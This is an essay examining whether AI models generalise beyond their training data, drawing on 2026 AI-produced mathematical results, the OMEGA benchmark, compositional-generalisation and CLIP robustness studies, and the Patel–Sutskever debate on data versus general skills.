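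The points of a square grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. They belong to a number system of degree 2, and systems of every higher degree also exist. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one system and take ever larger pieces of it. The model instead kept the size of the piece fixed and increased the degree. If f is half the degree, this gives at most A^f points and roughly B^f pairs, where B is slightly larger than A. The exponent is log B / log A, which stays above 1 however large f becomes.

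Most parts of the construction were already in the literature. Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to build infinite towers of number systems whose complexity stays bounded as the degree rises. An argument much like one by Ellenberg and Venkatesh supplies the many numbers of absolute value 1 that the construction needs. The new step was to let the degree go to infinity in this problem, though researchers had already used such towers to build error-correcting codes and pack spheres.

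Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that people missed it because any single fixed system gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so trying a few of them does not show that changing the system could help. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had looked for a counterexample using systems of bounded degree. He had thought of increasing the degree, but he found it intimidating and knew that it often fails. Most experts also believed the conjecture, so few had a reason to look for a counterexample.

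A later experiment suggests that the existing literature was enough for a persistent system to find the answer. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), many copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the problem without internet access and, over 15 rounds, arrived at the same central approach as OpenAI. This result supports that conclusion only if OpenAI's solution was not in Gemini's training data.

### A map with no inverse

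The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which move each point of space to another point using formulas built from addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, one can undo the map near any given point. The conjecture is that another polynomial map then undoes it everywhere. This is easy to see in one dimension, where a polynomial with constant nonzero slope is a straight line.

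In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that came from work with Claude Fable. Writing u for 1 + xy and v for 4 + 3xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to

(u³z + y²uv, y + 3xu²z + 3xy²v, 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A reader can check those three points by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also verified the result with the proof checker Isabelle.

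Finding the map was much harder than checking it. The mathematician Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the determinant of a map like this could have about 1,300 coefficients besides the constant, all of which must be zero, while a general map of the same degree has only 360 coefficients to adjust. He concludes that brute force was highly unlikely to find it. His argument doesn't rule out a search guided by some idea about where to look.

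Mathematicians later found such an idea, which Tao explains using polynomial multiplication. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) factors into a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways, so three inputs give the same output. But if the two factors share no root, a small change to the cubic does not mix them up, so the multiplication can be undone locally. These facts are familiar, but it was difficult to find a slice of this picture that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation of why one exists. The explanation came after the discovery, so it may not be how the model found the map.

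In the announcement, Alpöge credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. There is also some direct evidence that the answer was not in the training data. A couple of days after the discovery, Cook (2026, *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*) asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before someone found the counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found one and that the problem was still open.

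### A proof that no shortcut exists

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, at first thought OpenAI's model had proved Erdős's conjecture, and was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but he thought a proof would have required a major new idea. The proof of VP ≠ VNP is therefore a useful third case, because it establishes that something does not exist.

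For a table of numbers with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 table, each is a sum of more than six billion terms. A standard method finds the determinant in about 1,500 operations, but nobody knew a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and in 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that there was none. VP is the class of polynomials computable with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially. VNP is a class that includes all of VP as well as the permanent.

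Anthropic and OpenAI published separate AI-written proofs of the conjecture on 23 November 2026. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains Anthropic's result in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Computing the permanent of an n-by-n table takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some positive constant c. The polynomial n^k equals 2^(k log n), with logarithms to base 2. Once log n is greater than (k/c)³, the lower bound is larger than n^k, so no polynomial number of operations is enough.

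Trying one method of calculation after another could never prove that VP ≠ VNP, because there are infinitely many methods. It is harder to say what was new in the proof. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that it runs to 70 pages and that the proof checker Lean had checked it before any human mathematician did. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that many of the recent results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are grids of numbers with any number of dimensions, and takes this as a sign that AI is creating general mathematical tools. If so, these results involve more than recombination. But Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni had long ago proposed using geometry to attack such questions, so mathematicians will have to work out how much of the framework is new.

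### How often the models succeed

Three successes are not enough to work out a success rate, but a larger set of results from OpenAI allows an estimate. On 6 October 2026, the company released 722 papers with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given one model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems posed.

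They estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 worth of computation. If each failure cost as much as a success, the total cost including failures was $1,100 to $11,000 per result. OpenAI has not disclosed which problems the model failed to solve, so it is impossible to tell whether those problems needed different kinds of idea from the ones it solved.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) avoids the problem of companies choosing which results to show by counting solutions to the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics. Of these, 32 were resolved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates that notable conjectures have had a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, about 0.35 of the 100 problems would be solved in six months on average.

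Counterexamples do not explain the difference. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, they made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in the October papers was similar, at 21%.

### Recombination and repeated attempts

The unit distance proof largely recombined known methods, which critics can hold against the models, but much human mathematics does the same. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer repeats the common observation that mathematicians have a few tricks that they reuse. He found one of his own tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he considered as far apart as possible.

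Solving a hard problem can also require recombining existing ideas. In March 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, would require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. Alpöge and Claude proved it in November. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that he steered the work towards combining two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, and that Claude then made dozens of suggestions that left him in awe. Because Alpöge steered the work, the proof cannot show what Claude would have done alone.

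The objection would have more force if some problems needed methods that can't be made by combining existing ones. Fortnow thinks that P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, is one of them. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he predicts that AI will not find the necessary techniques on its own. He wrote this before the proof of VP ≠ VNP, but in December he still told readers not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon. According to Root.cz, however, the November results made the computer scientist Scott Aaronson feel for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away.

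Another worry is that a machine could find a proof by making many attempts, without much insight. Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the number of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints amount to k yes-or-no answers, someone without them could try all 2^k possibilities. That is about a thousand for ten answers and a trillion for forty, so a machine could find a proof this way if it needs few hints. Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needed few, starting with "look for a counterexample", and that some celebrated human proofs needed many more. Nobody has made the measure precise enough to test this guess, and he expected AI to solve harder problems soon.

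Mathematicians also make many attempts, and most of their failures go unpublished. Noga Alon believes that everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about Erdős's problem. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that a group with the right expertise could have found the counterexample with about as much effort as the nine people spent studying it, but nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. Repeated attempts do matter when judging reliability. The output of a model that solves 9% of problems needs checking, and Wood warns that models often produce proofs that turn out to be wrong.

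### Answers that a program can check

In a search with a verifier, one program proposes answers and another tests them until an answer passes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes open problems chosen so that a program can check any proposed solution, such as finding elliptic curves of high rank.

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. If x and y are fractions at two points on the curve, the line through those points usually meets the curve at a third point whose coordinates are also fractions. The curve's rank is the number of independent points needed to generate all the other such points in this way, apart from a finite set. In 2006 the mathematician Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28, and AI-assisted searches in 2026 built on his technique.

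A curve that breaks the rank record is new by definition, and a program can check it, so the first three steps of the argument would hold. The fourth step would fail because an ordinary program with no training data could also find such a curve by running a known search method for long enough. Finding more high-rank curves also cannot settle whether ranks have an upper limit, which is still an open question. The unit distance and VP ≠ VNP proofs are better evidence of generalisation because they settled questions about infinitely many cases.

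People rely on checking too, and a proof is valuable partly because others can verify it. But reinforcement learning works best where a program can score the answers, so success in mathematics may not carry over to tasks without a clear test. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Memory and unpublished work

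Piffer (2026), in *AI Isn't Outthinking Mathematicians. It's Out-Remembering Them*, attributes part of the models' success to memory. A person can hold only a few unfamiliar items in mind, while a model can keep hundreds of equations and abandoned attempts in its input. Tsimerman similarly says that AI systems can explore difficult territory for longer without getting overwhelmed.

A larger memory may help explain how a model reached a new result, but the result is still new. People also extend their memory with paper and notation, and writing down the intermediate steps doesn't make a proof less original. A larger memory does make the comparison with people less direct, since a model could outperform them by keeping track of more, even if its ideas were no better.

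Exposure to unpublished work is more serious because it undermines the first step of the argument. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that, hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described progress he had made with Alpöge, building on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it applied its model to the Millennium Prize Problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one.

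Even a rumour like that is useful, because people learn from it that a solution is within reach. Mathematicians pick up such hints at seminars and over coffee, and they are expected to acknowledge ideas that influenced them. Wood points out that it is harder to tell from a model's paper which work influenced it. If a person failed to cite closely related work, readers would assume that the person did not know it, but a model has probably trained on it. The Navier–Stokes result is therefore poor evidence for the argument unless the dispute is resolved, but the three main cases are unaffected.

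### What OMEGA measured

*OMEGA*, a 2025 benchmark by Sun, Hu and colleagues, tests generalisation in mathematics while controlling which problems a model practises on. It distinguishes three kinds:

- **Exploratory generalisation** applies a known method to a harder case. A model might practise counting rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon, and then have to do it for a 12-sided figure.
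- **Compositional generalisation** combines methods that the model practised separately. After finding common factors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials, it might have to find the common factor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4, which is x² + 1.
- **Transformative generalisation** replaces a familiar method that no longer works well. In training, the model counts words by going through cases. In the test, it has to count words of length n made from three letters, each available n − 1 times. The quick way is to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that use one letter throughout, which gives 240 for n = 5.

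The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion weights on 1,000 problems for each test. On one kind of logic puzzle, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the difficulty levels used in training, and reached 83% on harder puzzles. On problems that required combining skills, accuracy typically rose by less than 6 percentage points, even where the separate skills had improved a great deal. On the transformative problems, accuracy often stayed at 0%. In one case it fell from 70% to 40%, apparently because training had strengthened the familiar method.

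The compositional result fits the finding by He and colleagues that practice on single operations does little to improve performance on sequences of them. Sun and colleagues concluded more broadly that reinforcement learning alone does not produce the creative leaps needed for new strategies. The 2026 proofs do not directly contradict this, because they came from far larger models with much broader training. But they do show that some language models can combine distant methods on problems much harder than OMEGA's.

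The unit distance proof also meets OMEGA's definition of transformative generalisation. The familiar method, which used one fixed number system, could not beat Erdős's bound, and the model replaced it with a different method. The new method had precedents in other areas, but OMEGA requires a method to be new only to the problem at hand, not to mathematics. Counting everything and subtracting the exceptions can also qualify, even though it is a standard textbook technique.

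OMEGA still measures how often models solve problems of a known kind after training on known problems. The proofs cannot provide such a rate, because they record only successes, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data of the models that produced them. The proofs refute the claim that networks can never change strategy, but a model that can change strategy might still fail to do so on most of the problems that require it.

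## How the choice of training data affects generalisation

Broad training data may help explain why the models behind the 2026 proofs could change strategy while those in the OMEGA experiments usually could not. The size, diversity and coverage of a training set could all matter. Size is the number of examples. Diversity is the number of different things that appear in them, such as shapes and colours. Coverage is the set of combinations that occur, for instance whether any of the triangles are blue. Photographing the same red circles again increases size but not diversity or coverage.

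In data from the web, all three tend to grow together, so it is hard to tell which one caused an improvement. Even very large collections have poor coverage. LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million captioned images, has few or no examples of many plausible pairings, such as "melted apple".

### Varying one property at a time

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separated the three properties with simple artificial pictures. Each picture had two labelled attributes, such as a digit and its colour, and each attribute had n possible values. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 from scratch to name both attributes. Every value appeared in k combinations during training, so the network trained on nk of the n² combinations and was tested on the rest. They chose the point in training at which the network did best on the test, which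 gave it an advantage.

When each attribute had three values and each value appeared in two training combinations, the network was almost perfect on familiar combinations. On new ones, accuracy typically fell by 27% to 95%, although in every dataset it fell by only 3% to 17% for at least one attribute. Accuracy at recognising coloured digits fell from nearly 100% to about 22%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three digits. This is probably because each colour had appeared with only two of the three digits in training, so the network could use colour to rule out the third, which was always the right answer in the test.

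With four times as many pictures of the same combinations, accuracy on new combinations was still 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. That experiment was unfairly hard because each digit came in only one colour, so no number of pictures could show which feature was the digit and which was the colour. But Uselis and colleagues also found that extra pictures did not help with a set of photographs of real objects, where each value appeared in two combinations.

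Better coverage did help. With ten digits, ten colours and 60,000 pictures in each case, average accuracy on new combinations was 66.0% when each digit came in four colours and 95.1% when it came in eight. Adding more digits and colours also helped, even when each still appeared in the same number of combinations. This is more surprising, because the training data then contains a smaller share of the possible combinations. If each digit and colour appears in two combinations, that share falls from two thirds with three digits and three colours to a fifth with ten of each. Similarly, Li and Webb's networks needed a large vocabulary before they could use words in new roles.

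### Filling in the missing combinations

A simple calculation shows how a few combinations could be enough. Suppose a network represents shape i in colour j by the vector

e(i, j) = uᵢ + vⱼ

where uᵢ depends only on the shape and vⱼ only on the colour. Let the shapes be circle, square and triangle, and the colours red, green and blue. This table shows which of the nine combinations are in the training data.

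| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Yes | Yes | No |
| Square | No | Yes | Yes |
| Triangle | Yes | No | Yes |

The vector for the missing blue circle is

e(1, 3) = e(1, 2) − e(2, 2) + e(2, 3)

or green circle minus green square plus blue square. The right-hand side is (u₁ + v₂) − (u₂ + v₂) + (u₂ + v₃), and everything cancels except u₁ + v₃. If the green circle is (2, 3), the green square (5, 3) and the blue square (6, 6), then the blue circle must be (3, 6). The same method gives the red square and the green triangle.

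The combinations in the training data have to be linked by shared shapes and colours. Suppose there are four shapes and four colours, and circles and squares appear only in red and green, while triangles and stars appear only in blue and yellow. Each value (a shape or a colour) then appears in two combinations, but no chain of shared values connects a circle to blue. Uselis and colleagues avoid this by arranging their combinations in a single loop, and they prove that two combinations per value are then enough for a classifier to get every new combination right.

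Their proof mistakenly treats the six equations in the three-by-three case as independent. The vectors for the red circle, green square and blue triangle have the same sum as those for the other three training combinations, so any five of the six determine the sixth. The result still holds, and the extra combination provides a useful check. Red circle minus red triangle plus blue triangle also gives the blue circle, and if the two answers differ, the encoding is not additive.

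When the encoding is not additive, each combination has a part of its own, wᵢⱼ, and e(i, j) = uᵢ + vⱼ + wᵢⱼ. The estimate for the blue circle is then wrong by

w₁₂ − w₂₂ + w₂₃ − w₁₃

The last term applies only to the blue circle, so it can't be learned from the six training combinations, however many pictures of them there are. The vectors may still contain all the information about shape and colour. A classifier trained on all nine combinations might classify every vector correctly, even if one trained on six misclassified the blue circle.

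The theorem assumes that the encoding is additive for the missing combinations as well as those in the training data, and ordinary training does not guarantee this. In the experiments, encodings became strongly additive only when the training data covered more than about 75% of combinations. Accuracy on new combinations then exceeded 90% on most datasets. At moderate coverage, a classifier trained on every combination could identify both attributes perfectly from the network's vectors, but the network got only 60% to 80% of new combinations right. So the networks needed far more combinations to develop an additive encoding than the theorem requires once they have one.

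In a follow-up, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue that an additive encoding is necessary as well as useful. They consider a fixed network with a simple classifier on top, and require the classifier to give the same probabilities whichever suitable set of combinations it was trained on. For attributes with two values, they prove that the encoding must then be additive, and that changing the shape and changing the colour must move the vector in perpendicular directions. They acknowledge that requiring identical probabilities is an idealisation. A network could fall short of it and still classify many new combinations correctly.

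They also measured how additive the encodings of widely used image models are. A sum of separate parts accounted for 40% to 60% of the relevant variation in the encodings, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Models with more additive encodings did better on new combinations. Better training could have improved both, but the correlation fits the pattern in the networks trained from scratch.

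### What made CLIP robust

The best-studied case of broad training data is CLIP, the OpenAI model from 2021 that matches pictures with captions. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's vector with the vectors for phrases such as "a photo of a cat". Models trained on ImageNet typically lost 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test, but CLIP lost only 6. It also did far better on sketches than those models. Although CLIP is now old, researchers can still compare training sets by training new models of the same design on data they control.

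Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five explanations for CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the use of captions in training, the use of phrases in testing and the type of loss. Models that are more accurate on ordinary photographs are usually more accurate on unusual ones too, so the researchers measured how much more accurate each model was on unusual images than an ImageNet model with the same accuracy on ordinary images would be.

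To test the effect of language, researchers recovered the original Flickr captions for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. Networks trained on these pictures with captions were no more robust than networks trained on them with plain labels. The researchers also trained a network on 15 million Flickr pictures, using the captions only to look for category names. It was about as robust as a CLIP model trained on the full captions. Earlier work had found that removing training images at random lowered accuracy without changing this measure of robustness. These results left the distribution of images as the main cause, but did not identify what about the distribution mattered.

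CLIP might have seen the test images, or similar ones, during training. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues checked this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), using ImageNet-Sketch, a test made of black-and-white drawings. They found that LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the drawings. They then took a smaller version of that collection, removed 8.3 million images that were more similar to a test drawing than any image in ImageNet was, and trained CLIP on the rest. Its accuracy on the drawings fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on photographs would have scored about 14%.

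Removing the closest matches to a drawing of a dog leaves plenty of other drawings in the data, so this result is weaker evidence than it seemed that CLIP can generalise well beyond its training images. For a later paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 images by hand, trained a classifier to separate natural images from renditions such as sketches, paintings and clip art, and used it to select 57 million natural images. The table compares CLIP models trained on this set and on two others of the same size.

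| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

The model trained only on natural images was slightly better on natural test images but less than half as accurate on renditions. The ratio stayed about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images. The 2023 result therefore depended on the renditions left in the data, which made up at least 6.4% of one filtered training set. Much of CLIP's apparent robustness to new styles came from training on those styles.

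The two results don't rule out a more limited kind of generalisation. If CLIP trained on drawings of cats and photographs of both cats and dogs, it would have to combine a familiar style with a familiar animal to recognise a drawing of a dog. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this by training CLIP models on controlled mixtures of styles. All the models were trained on photographs of every category and tested on sketches of a fixed set of categories.

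| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of some other categories | 19.2% |
| Four other styles | 30.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of some other categories | 28.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of things that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| Four other styles and sketches that included the tested categories | 44.3% |

Training on other styles, such as paintings and clip art, raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points, even though the training data included no sketches from the test's collection. Adding sketches of some categories made the results slightly worse. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was learning a shortcut. If only cats and horses appeared as sketches in training, a model could learn that any sketch must show one of them. When they instead used sketches of things that were not possible answers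 in the test, this shortcut could not produce a wrong answer, and accuracy rose to 36.9%. Showing only some categories in a given style can therefore reduce accuracy, because the network can learn to associate the style with those categories.

The models failed on quick doodles even after training on all the other styles, apparently because they processed doodles with few of the internal features they used for other pictures. The experiments also qualify the 2022 finding about language. Ordinary classifiers became more robust with more styles, but CLIP consistently did better, so captions may also help.

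### Common and rare concepts

In these experiments, a style or category was either present or absent, but in web data the number of examples also varies enormously. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five training collections and tested 34 models on them, including CLIP models and image generators. For classification, the average accuracy on a concept roughly followed

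accuracy = a + b × log f

where f is the number of training examples of the concept, and a and b depend on the model and the test. Every tenfold increase in examples therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. If 100 examples gave 30% and 1,000 gave 40%, it would take 100,000 to reach 60%.

The researchers found the same relationship in artificial data, and again after removing the 50 million training images most similar to the tests. This suggests that the relationship doesn't arise just because rare concepts are harder, as a rare species of bird might be if it looks like several others. Most concepts were rare, and largely the same ones were rare in every collection, so collecting more data from the web would not easily provide enough examples of them.

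A follow-up paper, *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), found that CLIP's ability to recombine objects rises with how often each object appeared in its training data. Frequency may predict success partly because it reflects diversity and coverage, since an object that appears in 100,000 web images will usually appear in far more settings than one that appears in 100. The result would then be consistent with the finding that more pictures of the same combinations do not help.

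### When a network begins to learn new tasks

Diversity can also determine whether a network learns how to learn. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers to find a hidden rule from examples in the prompt. Each rule was a set of eight numbers. An example consisted of eight inputs and one output, which was the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by the matching number in the rule, plus some random noise. The transformer saw only the inputs and outputs of up to 16 examples, and had to predict each output from its inputs and the examples before it.

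A version with one hidden number shows the two ways of solving such tasks. Suppose the training tasks were "multiply by 2" and "multiply by 5", and the prompt shows that 1 gives 3 and 2 gives 6. A learner that assumes the task must be one it already knows gives each known rule a weight proportional to

exp(−(sum of squared errors) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. With the value from the experiment, 0.25, nearly all the weight goes to "multiply by 2", so for the input 4 it predicts 8. A learner that allows for any multiplier can use ridge regression, a standard method that fits a line while pulling the estimate slightly towards zero:

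multiplier = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²) = 15 / 5.25 ≈ 2.86

It predicts 11.4, much closer to the right answer of 12.

With few training tasks, up to about 64, the transformers behaved like the first learner and failed on new tasks. With more, they moved towards the second. The effect of extra data changed somewhere between about 16,000 and 33,000 tasks (2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵). Below that threshold, more examples of the same tasks made the transformers rely more heavily on their training tasks. Above it, more examples of the same tasks brought them closer to ridge regression. So more data of the same kind can either help or hinder generalisation, depending on how diverse the data already are.

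The training loss does not explain this change, because the first learner always has the lowest possible loss on a fixed list of tasks. The transformers generalised by doing slightly worse on their training tasks than they could have, so their inductive bias must have favoured the general method once the list was long enough. A stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of tasks needed for generalisation, while adding layers or widening the network increased it.

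Raventós and colleagues drew the hidden numbers in the training and test tasks from the same distribution, although they describe the new tasks as fundamentally new. Every test task was still a linear rule with eight numbers. The experiment shows how a network can generalise from a list of tasks to the whole family they came from, but not that it could learn a different kind of rule.

Each training sequence also contained examples of a single task, so the earlier examples always helped to predict the later ones. Natural text is only partly like this. It is bursty, meaning that an unusual name or topic tends to occur several times close together and then not again for a long time. If related examples were scattered at random, using the earlier part of a sequence would reduce the loss much less, so training would do little to encourage in-context learning.

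The tasks in the experiment were also equally common, whereas some real tasks are far more common than others. If one task supplied 90% of the sequences and 20,000 others shared the rest, the number of tasks would overstate the diversity of the data. A network might memorise the common task and still need a general method for the rare ones. The threshold of about 2¹⁴ tasks is therefore specific to this experiment and can't be used to estimate one for language models.

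### More tasks or more general skills

These results bear on a dispute about why language models have improved so quickly. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that the main cause is more and better data. He thinks developers have widened the training distribution until it includes most of the tasks people try, without making models much better at learning from each example. On this view, a model drafts a good contract because its developer paid lawyers to produce many similar examples.

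Patel treats reinforcement learning as part of the same process, because the developer in effect uses computation to generate new training data from the model's best attempts. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds, so experts first have to supply demonstrations. According to Patel, each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example solutions, marking schemes and explanations. He describes the result as "a billion grafts of carefully constructed examples sewn together".

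His evidence is mostly indirect. Companies that supply expert data earn billions of dollars a year, and their job advertisements describe very specific tasks, such as converting old documents into polished Word files. This shows that developers find such data worth buying, but not how well the models would do without it. A developer might pay for a small improvement in a skill that the model had largely acquired elsewhere.

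Patel also cites Epoch AI's estimate that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. He reasons that competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers through its public interface, but can't copy training methods this way, so data must be the main source of progress. But a model trained on another's answers might pick up general skills from them as well as particular ones. Training methods also spread when researchers publish them or move between companies.

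The opposing view is that broad training data itself produces general skills. A network trained on enough different tasks may learn a general method because it works better than thousands of separate ones, and can then apply that method to tasks it wasn't trained on. The regression experiment is a clear small-scale example. Results on the private ARC-AGI-3 games and open problems in mathematics are evidence that something similar happens in large models, although practice on similar games and problems probably helped.

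The two views are partly compatible, and the experiment with sketches suggests how they could both be right. Training on other styles, without any sketches, raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%. Adding sketches to the training data, including sketches of the tested categories, raised it to 44.3%. Training on other styles therefore provided about 43% of the total improvement, and the rest required training on sketches. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for the skills of a modern language model.

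Whether a model can generalise beyond its training data may matter little to a company for common office tasks, because the company can pay for the data once and use the resulting skill in billions of conversations. It matters more for work that regularly involves problems unlike any in the training data. Patel gives software engineering as an example, and bets that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote.

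A direct test would keep the amount of training data fixed and vary how many fields it came from. Developers could train one model on expert examples from 10 professions, another on examples from 100 and a third on examples from 1,000. All three would start from the same pretrained network, and their expert data would exclude the same 50 professions. If Patel is right, the three should do about equally well on the excluded professions. If breadth produces general skills, the third should do best, and its advantage should be largest on tasks that have little in common with any in its training.

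The developers could then measure how many expert examples each model needs to learn one of the missing professions. On Patel's account, the thousandth profession should take nearly as many examples as the tenth, whereas if models learn general skills, each new profession should take fewer. Companies that buy expert data may already have relevant records. However, the number of examples needed could fall just because later professions are more similar to earlier ones, so the test would also have to vary how closely the missing professions resemble those in the training data.

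## How much data networks and people need

Patel's claim that each new skill takes hundreds of experts is about sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Generalisation is how well the learner performs on new cases, however much data it used, but the two are closely linked. Suppose one student scores 80% on a chemistry exam after 50 practice questions and another needs 500. If none of the practice questions appear in the exam, the first student must have learned more from each one that applied to other questions. So for new cases of a familiar kind, the same learning curve shows both generalisation, as the score after 50 questions, and sample efficiency, as the number of questions needed to score 80%.

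Learning from few examples is a weaker sign of good generalisation when the new cases come from a different distribution. A network that relies on one hospital's stamp on its X-rays may need very few examples to do well at that hospital, because the stamp is easy to spot, and then fail at another. People and networks can also learn differently even when they need similar amounts of data. *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics*, a 2024 comparison of how people and networks learn to classify images, found that the networks matched people's data efficiency but showed a "generalisation lag", with accuracy on new images trailing accuracy on the training images.

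### The argument that people learn better

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are a more extreme version of the first student, because developers train them on every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

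Sutskever points out that people learn to speak, drive and program from a small fraction of the data that networks use. This means people get more out of each example, unless they start with knowledge that networks lack. He accepts that evolution may have given people such a head start in vision and movement, which mattered to their ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. But mathematics and programming are too recent for that, and people still learn them quickly and reliably. He takes this as a sign that people "might just have better machine learning, period".

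That last inference is open to doubt, because a new skill can draw on old abilities. Programming uses language, planning and keeping track of objects, so a head start in those would help with it.

Patel says that networks, besides needing more data than people, are harder to teach. A senior researcher can show a junior one some code and explain the thinking behind it, without setting a series of scored exercises. Sutskever attributes this to people having a good value function, an internal estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and a learner driver can tell when the car is drifting. In simple forms of RL, by contrast, a model learns nothing until it has finished the task and received a score. But Sutskever also said that a network without a value function could do anything that a network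 with one can, only more slowly. He believes that a more basic principle is missing but declined to say what it is, so outsiders cannot assess that part of his case.

He spoke before the models of 2026. GPT-6 Astra has since won unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person who succeeds at them. Astra learned those games in context, but only after an enormous amount of training, so his argument is now stronger as a claim about training than about learning in context.

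### Counting the words

Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives the best-known figures. He assumes that a person hears or reads 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours a day, which comes to 210 million words over 18 years, and he rounds this to 200 million. He estimates that leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens would have 50,000 to 500,000 times as much data as the person. Patel calls the difference "close to a million fold", which would require about 200 trillion tokens. An English word averages about 1.3 tokens, so counting both sides in tokens would lower all these ratios by about a quarter.

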